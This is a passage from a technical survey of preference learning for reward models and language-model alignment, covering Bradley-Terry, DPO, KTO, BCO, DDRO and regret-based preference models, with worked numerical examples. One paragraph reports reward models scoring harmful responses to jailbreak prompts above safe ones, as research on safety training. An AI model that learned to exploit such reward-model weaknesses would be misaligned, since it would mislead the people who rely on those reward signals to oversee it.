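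The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the annotators made more mistakes. Bradley-Terry was ahead when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. With k = 1, the classifiers were ahead at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They also generally did better on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

The classifiers' advantage must come from how well the methods learn from limited, noisy data. It can't come from a false assumption about people in the Bradley-Terry model, because the simulated annotators followed that model exactly. It isn't clear why the advantage switches at low error rates.

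Best-of-500 selection is also the test most favourable to the order-consistency argument, because only the ranking matters. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because training a language model with reinforcement learning for every run would have taken far too much compute. The results are good evidence that the classifier can rank responses well, but they don't show whether the differences between its scores are suitable for training a KL-penalised policy or a robot whose actions have random outcomes.

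In another set of runs, the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Sun and colleagues explain that comparisons across prompts tend to have larger differences in return, which are easier to judge. In a worked example with normally distributed returns, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of the returns raises this to 77.8%. Comparisons across prompts also help the classifier, because every response is compared with responses from the same pool. A golden reward model can score any two responses on one scale, but people may find it hard to compare a wedding note with an answer about tax.

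*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared Bradley-Terry models trained on pairwise comparisons with regression models trained on numerical ratings of the same responses, using two versions of the HelpSteer2 dataset. The regression models did much better, although earlier work had found the two methods about equal for models with around 70 billion parameters. This is further evidence that pairwise training isn't always best, but it doesn't replicate the winner/loser experiment because it used numerical ratings.

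### Using the win rate itself as the reward

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study a family of objectives based on win probabilities, which they call ΨPO. They apply a non-decreasing function Ψ to the probability that a response y beats another response y′, then average the result over y′ drawn from a fixed policy μ. The trained policy maximises this average minus a KL penalty.

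If Ψ is the logit and people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, each term is R(y) − R(opponent). The average is R(y) minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as with the true return. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is the win rate, and the method is called identity preference optimisation (IPO).

The winner/loser classifier falls between these two cases. Bradley-Terry in effect averages the logits, the classifier takes the logit of the average, and IPO uses the average without a logit. For returns of 0, 1 and 3, with opponents from all three, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the three rewards compare as follows:

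| Reward | Gap from 0 to 1 | Gap from 1 to 3 | Stacking is worthwhile above | Probability of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the logits (Bradley-Terry) | 1 | 2 | 33% | 84% |
| Logit of the average (classifier) | 0.78 | 1.45 | 35% | 75% |
| Average win rate (IPO) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 35% | 43% |

All three rank the responses in the same order, and a robot whose stack holds 40% of the time would make the right choice with any of them. However, the KL-penalised policies are very different.

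IPO doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the comparisons directly, using the quantity

h = log(π(winner)/π(loser)) − log(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser))

which measures how much more the trained policy π favours the winner than the reference policy does. Training minimises the average of (h − 1/(2β))², so each comparison pulls h towards a finite target. In the example with two notes and β = 1, the target for a's advantage over b is 0.5 when a wins and −0.5 when b wins. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, and with a uniform reference policy the trained model writes a 57% of the time.

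IPO's finite target protects against overconfidence. If *a* wins every comparison, Bradley-Terry's gap is infinite, and the optimal policy never writes *b*, however large β is. The winner/loser classifier has the same problem. With IPO, the average target is 0.5, so the policy writes *a* 62% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say that winning every comparison is common in small datasets. A note that 80% of annotators prefer has about a 51% chance of winning three comparisons out of three. They add that training a separate reward model also gives some protection, because its scores usually stay well short of infinite.

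If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the developer wants the optimal policy for the true return, IPO's reward is the wrong one. A smaller β would raise the 43% in the table but wouldn't restore the ratio between the gaps. IPO is more attractive when there is no single true return.

### Annotators who differ in ways the data don't record

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what Bradley-Terry learns when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as the annotator's income or which of two sets of instructions the annotator followed. They call this missing information hidden context.

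If every pair of responses is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the other responses.

If we ignore the small penalty on large scores, Bradley-Terry training stops when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The predicted number rises with the response's score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

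The logit of the winner/loser classifier also rises with the average win probability. When every pair is equally common, the two methods therefore rank all responses in the same order, even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The gaps between scores can still differ, as in the example with two notes.

The shared order may still be wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. Mentioning the grant makes the answer worth 1 less to them and 20 more to everyone else, so on average it adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry, the classifier and IPO all rank it lower. Regression on numerical ratings of each answer's worth would rank it higher.

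The problem isn't only that majorities outvote minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry can get the order wrong even if, for every pair, most people prefer the response with the higher average value. Here is an example with invented values:

| Response | Value to 51% of people | Value to 49% of people | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.10 | 51% |
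| B | 1 | 2 | 1.49 | 74.5% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 24.5% |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, and A has by far the highest average value. But B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the dataset, A would come first. So when annotators differ, the choice of which options to compare can change the orders that both Bradley-Terry and the classifier learn.

Annotators may also gain by lying. If the 51% pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and A, their favourite, would win.

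Siththaranjan and colleagues find that Bradley-Terry ranks responses correctly by average value if each response's value varies around its average independently and with the same distribution, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Without such conditions, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover that ranking.

They tested the effect with reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful response, a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful response above a safe one 25% of the time, against 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. The second model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response, so dropping the helpfulness comparisons wasn't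 a solution.

Their alternative predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that annotators applied different standards. When they ranked responses by a score near the bottom of the range, the best version preferred the harmful response for 13% of the prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

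## Training a language model directly on good/bad labels

Developers of language models often skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human judgements. With comparisons, this can give the same optimal policy as training a reward model first. Good/bad labels are harder to use this way, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 for every prompt, while a reward model's scores don't have to add up to any fixed total.

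### How DPO avoids the normalising term

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum and solves it for the reward. For a prompt x and response y,

R(x, y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, written u below. The second is the normalising term, and computing it would require summing over every possible response to the prompt.

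In the earlier example with β = 1, the warm note has a return of 2 and the curt one has a return of 0. The optimal policy raises the warm note's share from 10% to 45%, so the implicit rewards are log(0.45/0.1) = 1.51 for the warm note and log(0.55/0.9) = −0.49 for the curt one. Both are 0.49 below the true returns, because log Z = 0.49.

A comparison depends only on the difference between two returns. The normalising term is the same for both notes, so it cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

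loss = −log σ(u(winner) − u(loser))

This loss contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the resulting optimal policy without Z:

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × (P(a preferred)/P(b preferred))^(1/β)

The reference policy's odds of writing the warm note are 1/9, and annotators prefer it with odds of e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.82, or a 45% probability of the warm note.

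### Why the term stays in a single label

Under the threshold model, a single label depends on the return itself:

P(good) = σ(R − c) = σ(u + β log Z(x) − c(x))

Each good/bad label applies to a single response, so there is no second response whose reward can be subtracted. A method that trains on labels therefore has to subtract some shift δ(x) from the implicit reward, and the right value is δ(x) = c(x) − β log Z(x). For the invitation with c = 1, the shift is 0.51.

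A separate reward model would learn this offset from the data, and the offset wouldn't affect the policy trained with that model. A language model's implicit reward can't include such an offset, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1. With β = 1, raising the implicit reward of every response by 1 would multiply every probability by about 2.7.

Suppose a developer ignores the problem and uses u as the classifier's logit. Fitting the labels exactly would then require implicit rewards of 1 for the warm note and −1 for the curt one. The policy would have to write the two notes with probabilities of 27% and 33%, which add up to only 60%, so no policy can fit the labels exactly. If the labelled notes come from the reference policy, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy writes the warm note 66% of the time instead of 45%.

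### KTO's reference point

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes its form from prospect theory. In this theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people as judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and as reacting more strongly to losses. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, give the loss for one response as

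if good: λ_D (1 − σ(u − βz))

if bad: λ_U (1 − σ(βz − u))

The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer count good or bad labels more heavily. The reference point uses z, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy on that prompt. The product βz equals the average implicit reward of the responses the trained policy writes.

This turns out to be a good substitute for the normalising term. At the KL-penalised optimum, every implicit reward is R − β log Z, so the average is the policy's average return minus β log Z. Subtracting one from the other removes Z:

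u − βz = R − (average return of the trained policy)

For the invitation, βz is 0.41, so the warm note scores 1.51 − 0.41 = 1.10, which equals its return of 2 minus the policy's average return of 0.90. KTO's exact reference point therefore suits annotators who label an output good when it is better than the model's usual output, and who raise that threshold as the model improves.

Estimating z separately for every prompt takes a lot of computation. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcut, which is to average the log ratio over other responses in the training batch and replace a negative average with zero. Jindal and colleagues use the plain batch average for a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it word by word. Their method beat the untrained model in 65.9%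 and 62.3% of comparisons on two datasets, as judged by a language model. But a batch average no longer matches each prompt's normalising term.

KTO's loss also has a different optimum from cross-entropy. Suppose a response gets a "good" with probability P, and let s = u − βz. With both weights equal to 1, its expected loss is

P(1 − σ(s)) + (1 − P)σ(s) = P + (1 − 2P)σ(s)

If P is above 0.5, raising s always lowers the loss, and if P is below 0.5, lowering s does. With c = 1, the warm note's P is 0.73 and the curt note's is 0.27, so the loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards writing only the warm note. The optimal policy under the KL penalty would write it 45% of the time. Real training runs are short and probably stop well before the policy writes only the warm note, but then the result depends on when they stop.

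The same shape gives KTO some protection against wrong labels. If a response labelled good scores 4 below the reference point, the slope of KTO's loss is only 0.02, compared with 0.98 for cross-entropy. The label therefore has little effect on training, even when it is correct and would be the most useful one to learn from.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the method of Jung and colleagues, uses cross-entropy with the shifted implicit reward as the logit. They justify it by proving that this loss is always above the DPO loss. For any two numbers v and w,

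(1 + e^−v)(1 + e^−w) = 1 + e^−v + e^−w + e^−(v+w) > 1 + e^−(v+w)

Since −log σ(v) = log(1 + e^−v), taking logarithms gives

−log σ(v) − log σ(w) > −log σ(v + w)

Now let v = u(winner) − δ and w = δ − u(loser). The left side is then the cross-entropy for labelling the winner good and the loser bad. δ cancels on the right side, which leaves the DPO loss. The inequality therefore holds for every shift δ.

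The exact gap between the two losses is

log(1 + (e^−v + e^−w)/(1 + e^−(v+w)))

Jung and colleagues' printed proof mistakenly moves e^−v + e^−w outside the logarithm, but this doesn't affect the inequality or the choice of shift. For a given pair, v + w is fixed, so the gap between the two losses is smallest when v = w, which puts δ halfway between the two implicit rewards. If the implicit rewards are 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13, while the cross-entropy is 1.36 with no shift and 0.63 with a shift of 2.

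Single labels don't come in pairs, so there is no midpoint to take for each pair, and BCO uses one shift for the whole dataset. The shift is halfway between the average implicit reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones, and BCO updates it as a moving average. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, warn that this shift can drift towards whichever label is more common in a batch. They used one person's writing as good examples and other people's as bad, which gave them far more bad examples than good ones, so they kept a separate moving average for each label.

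BCO also corrects for differences between the prompts of good and bad examples. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-ups will be for writing and most of its thumbs-downs for code. BCO multiplies the loss on each bad example by p+(x)/p−(x), which is how much more common the prompt is among good examples than among bad ones. It estimates this ratio by training a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label was good.

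Suppose writing prompts make up 80% of the good pool and 20% of the bad pool, and coding prompts make up the rest of each. Without the correction, the ideal logit shifts by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for every piece of writing and by −1.39 for every piece of code. These shifts are prompt offsets, which the policy can't represent. The correction removes them as long as the two datasets differ only in how common each prompt is.

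### Does a lower bound loss mean the same policy?

Minimising an upper bound doesn't necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. In the earlier example, annotators prefer the warm note in 80% of comparisons, the reference policy writes each note half the time, and β = 1. DPO's optimal policy writes the warm note 80% of the time, but BCO's writes it 94% of the time, because BCO doubles the reward gap as the winner/loser classifier does.

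| Share of warm notes | DPO loss | BCO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.500 | 1.088 |
| 94% | 0.615 | 1.001 |

Moving from the first policy to the second lowers BCO's loss but raises DPO's. Without any shift, minimizing cross-entropy would give 89%, so in this example the shift tightens the bound but moves the optimal policy further from DPO's.

The bound is also weak here. BCO's loss can't go below 1.001, so the bound guarantees only that the DPO loss is below 1.001. The untrained reference policy, whose implicit rewards are all zero, already has a DPO loss of log 2 = 0.693. With two notes like these, the bound can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy only if annotators agree with each other at least 89% of the time.

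Labeling single responses avoids the doubled gap, but the shared shift remains a problem. Suppose the data contain the wedding invitation and a request for a condolence letter equally often, and the reference policy writes the better response 10% of the time for each. The returns are 0 and 2 for the invitation, with a threshold of 1, and 0 and 4 for the letter, with a threshold of 2. BCO gives the good and bad pools equal weight, which changes the correct shift for the invitation from 0.51 to −0.27.

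| Prompt | Right shift | Better response, KL-penalised optimum | Better response, BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | −0.27 | 45% | 43% |
| Condolence letter | −1.27 | 86% | 62% |

BCO's averaging rule settles on a shift of −0.22 for both prompts, which is nearly right for the invitation but much too high for the letter. Even with a single prompt, the rule gives exactly the right shift only if the KL divergence from the good pool to the bad one equals the divergence in the other direction, and in the condolence example the two differ.

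The policies are the same if the labels follow the threshold model, the loss is cross-entropy and every prompt gets its own correct shift. One shift is enough if all prompts need the same one. They are guaranteed to need the same shift when β = 1 and the bad responses are a representative sample from the reference policy, because multiplying the reference policy by the density ratio p+/p− then gives p+, whose probabilities already add up to 1 for each prompt.

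When neither condition holds, a developer has two safer options. They can train a separate classifier and use its logit as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, where prompt offsets don't change the optimal policy. Or they can pair a good response with a bad one to the same prompt and use DPO. Pairing cancels both the normalising term and the threshold, but it needs prompts with responses labelled good and responses labelled bad.

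### BCO's experiments

Jung and colleagues trained two language models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, with β = 0.1 and used GPT-4 as the judge. They started with comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, a collection of scored responses. Every prompt had both a chosen and a rejected response, so the prompt correction did not apply.

On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved the win rate by only about half as much as DPO. Cross-entropy without a shift also did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved cross-entropy on both datasets and with both models, and the shifted version did better than DPO for StableLM on Anthropic-HH and for Mistral on UltraFeedback. The bound can't explain those two results, since it justifies BCO only as an approximation to DPO.

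To imitate real user feedback, they then took one model's responses from UltraFeedback and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Question-answering prompts got far fewer thumbs-ups than open-ended ones. These are StableLM's win rates against the responses of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model whose responses it trained on:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18% |
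| With the shift | 13.75% |
| With the prompt correction | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

The full method averaged eight prompt classifiers, and with only one the win rate was 14.60%. The paper's text gives the gain from averaging as 21.59% to 25.09%, which conflicts with its table. The prompt correction improved BCO's results for both language models on all three datasets of this kind, while KTO did not improve StableLM on two of them.

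A more controlled test varied how many prompts had both a good and a bad response. The remaining good responses came from one set of tasks and the remaining bad ones from another. When only a quarter of the data had both, StableLM did worse on the tasks that supplied the bad responses after training with KTO, or with BCO without the prompt correction, than it had before training, while full BCO still improved it. The experiments are evidence that both corrections help in practice, but a win rate can't show whether the policy is the KL-penalised optimum.

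### Losses as measures of how far apart the pools are

A classifier can do no better than guess if the good and bad pools are identical, and it can be perfect if they have nothing in common. Its lowest possible loss therefore measures how different the pools are. Statisticians call such a measure a divergence. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, match the loss of each method to one:

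lowest BCO loss = log 4 − 2 × (Jensen-Shannon divergence)

lowest KTO loss = 1 − (total variation distance)

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two pools give to any set of responses. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two pools' KL divergences from their equal mixture. For the warm and curt notes with an 80% preference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.193, which gives the loss of 1.001 in the table above. DPO's loss matches no standard divergence. In simulations with two bell curves, the measure it implies levelled off soonest as the curves moved apart. Haldar and colleagues expect this to limit DPO in safety training, where the pools should be very different.

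They also designed a new method, KLDO, around the KL divergence:

loss = −(average of u over good responses) + log(average of e^u over bad responses)

Adding the same constant to every implicit reward leaves this loss unchanged, so KLDO needs no separate global shift. Prompt offsets still affect the loss, because the second average runs over all prompts together.

The choice of divergence can change the optimal policy. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, derive the optimal implicit reward from the density ratio d = p+/p−. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, list a standard function for each divergence that converts implicit rewards into the scores inside the loss. Putting the two together gives:

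| Divergence | Implicit reward at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Total variation (KTO) | Plus infinity if d > 1, minus infinity if d < 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon (BCO) | log d |
| KL (KLDO) | log d, plus a constant |
| Reverse KL | log d |
| Hellinger | ½ log d |
| Pearson χ² | 2d, plus a constant |

If labels follow the threshold model, log d equals the return plus a prompt offset, so only the three middle rows with log d give the right gaps. Half of log d has the same effect as doubling β. The Pearson version exaggerates the gaps between the best responses, and total variation discards the gaps. By contrast, Kim and colleagues prove that a family of losses for comparisons has the same optimal policy as DPO. Those losses differ only in how much weight they give each pair during training.

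The formulas for these optimal policies include a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As with BCO, the loss can match the divergence only if that factor is 1 for every prompt or the shift supplies it. Otherwise, the divergence is only a lower bound on the loss.

Haldar, Xing and Song's method learns from ranked lists, and with two responses per list it reduces to training on winners and losers. They guarantee that the implicit reward preserves the order of the true reward, so a better response never gets a lower implicit reward than a worse one. The better response may still be less likely if the reference policy favours the worse one strongly enough. In the invitation example, the reference policy favours the curt note 9 to 1 and the gap in implicit reward is 2, so the warm note becomes the more likely one only if β is below 2/log 9 = 0.91.

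The method of Haldar, Mei and colleagues has yet another target, a policy that maximizes reward without a KL penalty, even though the loss contains β and a reference policy. The method samples responses from the current policy, sorts them into those with above-average and below-average reward, and trains the policy to separate the two groups. No response belongs to both groups, so the ideal implicit rewards are infinite for most of the divergences in the table. With unlimited samples per prompt, repeated rounds converge to a policy that produces only responses with the highest reward.

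### Copying the distribution of good responses

In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) seek a method that needs no model of how people choose. They point out that if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, more data won't necessarily bring DPO closer to those preferences. Their method, DDRO, trains the language model toward p+, the distribution of responses that annotators label good.

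DDRO assumes that the labelled responses come from the reference policy and that the share labelled good, α, is the same for every prompt. The reference policy is then a mixture of the two pools:

π_ref = α p+ + (1 − α) p−

If the trained policy π equals p+, this equation determines the ratio of bad to good:

p−/p+ = (π_ref/π − α)/(1 − α)

DDRO treats the right side as a prediction of the left and trains π with the logistic loss until the two match. If they match exactly, π equals p+. This avoids the problem of the missing normalising term, because p+ is already a probability distribution.

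But p+ isn't the reward-optimal policy. Under the threshold model, the good pool contains each response in proportion to π_ref × σ(R − c). This is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1 for the reward log σ(R − c), instead of R. Wang and colleagues chose a reward of the same form on purpose, with the reference response's reward in place of the threshold. For the invitation, the result depends on how strict the annotators are:

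| Threshold c | Warm notes in the good pool |
|---|---|
| −2 (lenient) | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 4 (strict) | 42% |

The reward-optimal policy with β = 1 writes the warm note 45% of the time, whatever the annotators' threshold. Lenient annotators approve nearly everything, so the good pool looks much like the reference policy, while very strict annotators produce a good pool close to the reward-optimal policy. DDRO's guarantee holds without any assumption about how people choose because DDRO has a different target, which the labels define directly.

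*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) improves on DDRO's training. DDRO is unstable because the ratio p−/p+ can grow without limit for responses that annotators almost never approve. DDRO therefore applies an extra function to the loss in practice, and the guarantee doesn't cover this modified version. The new method, RDRO, estimates p+/π_ref instead, which can't exceed 1/α, where α is the share of good responses. If 39% of responses are good, no response should become more than 2.6 times as likely as it was under π_ref.

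DDRO and RDRO each have a consistency theorem. If the language model can represent p+ and training finds the lowest loss, the average squared difference between π and p+ goes to zero as the data grow. The upper bound on this error shrinks like 1/√N + 1/√M for N good and M bad examples. DDRO's bound also has a factor of 1/m², where m is the probability of the rarest good response, but RDRO's does not. For long texts, m is extremely small, which makes this factor very large.

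Even RDRO's theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. Almost every individual long response has a tiny probability, so two policies that behave very differently can have a tiny squared difference. The theorem also assumes that α is the same for every prompt. If a developer sets α to 0.5 but annotators approve only 32% of the notes declining the invitation, RDRO's ideal policy writes the warm note 18% of the time instead of 23%. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail and suggest predicting α from the prompt. In their experiments, changing α had little effect on win rates.

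### Labels against comparisons in recent experiments

Takahashi and colleagues also compared the methods on four language models, using a dataset of 6,750 comparisons. DPO and SimPO, another comparison-based method, trained on the pairs. The other methods trained on the same responses as separate good and bad examples. The results are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers:

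| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO (labels) | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| DDRO (labels) | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| RDRO (labels) | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| DPO (comparisons) | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| SimPO (comparisons) | 6.6% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 15.9% |

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that RDRO matches or beats the comparison-based methods on larger models. But the Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters give opposite results, so the difference may come from the model family rather than size. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

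The label-based methods differed more on a dataset with only one response per prompt, which is closer to real user feedback. With Llama 8B, KTO reached 9.3%, DDRO 15.7% and RDRO 17.3%. DPO can't use such data because no prompt has two responses to compare.

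## Tasks with many steps: trajectories, segments and regret

A robot clearing a table makes many decisions, but a person gives the whole attempt a single label. The robot has to work out which decisions led to that label. It also has to allow for luck, because a poor decision sometimes turns out well. Neither problem arises when a language model's whole response counts as one action and nothing random happens afterwards.

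### A poor decision with a good label

Take the robot's choice between wiping around the cups (a return of 1) and stacking them (3 if the stack holds, 0 if it topples). This time the cups are wet, so the stack holds only 20% of the time. Stacking returns 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, which makes it the wrong decision. The robot tries both options equally often, and annotators label the results according to the threshold model:

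| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe around: chance of a "good" | 50% | 12% |
| Stack that holds: chance of a "good" | 88% | 50% |
| Stack that topples: chance of a "good" | 27% | 5% |
| All stacks: chance of a "good" | 39% | 14% |
| Stacks as a share of the good pool | 44% | 54% |

A simple way to use these labels is behaviour cloning, which here means training the robot to imitate only the attempts labelled good. With c = 1, the robot would stack the cups 44% of the time. Stricter annotators make this worse. With c = 3, few safe wipes meet the standard, so more than half of the good attempts are stacks, many of them lucky.

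The rest of the trajectory makes the label even less informative. If the robot has already earned 4 on the other side of the table and c = 1, almost every attempt is labeled "good", including 95% of those with a toppled stack. Stacks then make up 49% of the good pool, so imitating that pool barely changes what the robot does.

The alternative is to learn a reward for each step and plan with it. The classifier's logit is then the sum of these rewards minus a threshold. With enough varied data, the model learns that a stack that holds is worth 3, a toppled one 0 and a safe wipe 1. The robot averages the first two, weighted by how often each happens, and gets 0.6 for stacking. That is less than the 1 for a safe wipe, so it wipes around the cups. The threshold and the rest of the table don't affect this decision.

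This takes more information than imitation does. The robot needs the probability that the stack holds, 20%, and the reward model needs the outcome as an input. If the model's only input is the action "stack", it can learn only the average chance of a "good" label, which for c = 3 is higher for stacking than for wiping around. The effects of the steps also have to be distinguishable in the data. If the robot cleans the other side of the table only on attempts when it also stacks the cups, we can't tell from the labels which of the two the annotators liked.

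### Judging rewards or judging decisions

So far we have assumed that annotators judge results. Most work on comparisons also assumes this when people compare segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory. In the partial-return model, a person adds up the rewards in each segment, and the Bradley-Terry model uses these totals to give the probability that the person prefers one segment to the other.

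Knox and colleagues argue that the partial-return model leaves out things people care about. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the model predicts that people will tend to prefer the first.

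Their alternative is the regret model, in which people judge how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. It needs three definitions:

- V*(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if every later decision is optimal.
- Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards.
- A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage of the action. It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

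The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, and

P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(regret of b − regret of a)

In the goal example, each step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. A clip of two steps away from the goal has a regret of 4 and a clip of two steps towards it has a regret of 0, so people prefer the second clip 98% of the time.

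With the wet cups, V* is 1 and stacking has an advantage of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, whether or not the stack holds. The two models therefore treat luck differently:

| Comparison | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Safe wipe preferred to a stack that holds | 12% | 60% |
| Safe wipe preferred to a stack that topples | 73% | 60% |

People can probably judge either way. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and interface design influence which way people choose. The researchers also describe an intermediate version of regret, which is V* at the start of the segment, minus the rewards in it, minus V* at the end. This version accounts for where the segment leads but still credits the robot for good luck.

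The models agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. V* at the start is then the same for both, so it cancels and leaves the difference in returns. Two responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so the choice of model matters mainly for segments and for random outcomes.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare segments from a delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. The experiment shows that people care about where a segment starts and ends, but it couldn't test how they treat luck because actions in the game always had the same effect.

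### What each kind of comparison can reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length always determine the set of optimal policies. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, even if annotators never make mistakes. Regret can't go below 0, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach 0. The segments that annotators never rank below another are therefore the ones with zero regret, and the actions in them are the optimal ones.

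The partial-return model fails this test in several situations. Error-free comparisons can't show whether a gamble is worth taking, and comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal a constant added to every step. Even when nothing is random and no constant is added, Knox and colleagues show that short segments can hide the right decision. Here is a version with invented numbers. A robot can quit a job at a cost of 10 or finish it in two steps:

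| Cost per step of finishing | Total cost of finishing | Best decision | Preferred single step, partial return | Preferred single step, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Finish | A step towards finishing | A step towards finishing |
| 6 | 12 | Quit | A step towards finishing | Quitting |

Annotators who add up rewards and make no mistakes give the same answers in both cases, because one step has a smaller penalty than quitting. Two-step segments would distinguish the cases here, but for any fixed segment length, some longer task has the same problem.

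Comparisons of single-step segments by reward also can't reveal the discount factor γ. A robot that can get a reward of 1 now or 2 one step later should wait only if γ is above 0.5, but comparing the two rewards on their own gives the same result whatever γ is. Under the regret model, γ does affect the comparisons, because V* and Q* depend on it.

The regret model's advantage depends on annotators knowing what optimal behaviour looks like, which Knox and colleagues say is less likely where people have little expertise. If an annotator wrongly believes that wet cups stack well, the robot will learn that mistake from their regret-based comparisons. An annotator who judges only results doesn't need to know how often a stack of wet cups holds.

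### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Developers usually fit the partial-return model without knowing how their annotators judge. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what this produces if people actually judge by regret. The two models have the same form:

P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(sum of g over a − sum of g over b)

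In the partial-return model, g is the reward for a step, and in the regret model it is the step's optimal advantage, A*. Training is identical in both cases, so g learns whichever quantity produced the comparisons. If the comparisons were based on regret, a g interpreted as a reward is approximately A*.

Using the exact A* as the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Every state has at least one action with an advantage of 0, and no action has a positive advantage. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and the only way to earn it is to take an optimal action at every step. The greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest advantage in each state, does this, so it is optimal. Under any reward whose maximum in every state is 0, picking the action with the highest reward in each state is likewise optimal.

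This is also potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential. Averaged over the possible next states s′, the shaped reward r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s), so the immediate reward now contains all the information about future consequences. In small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience to learn a good policy from the advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was estimated.

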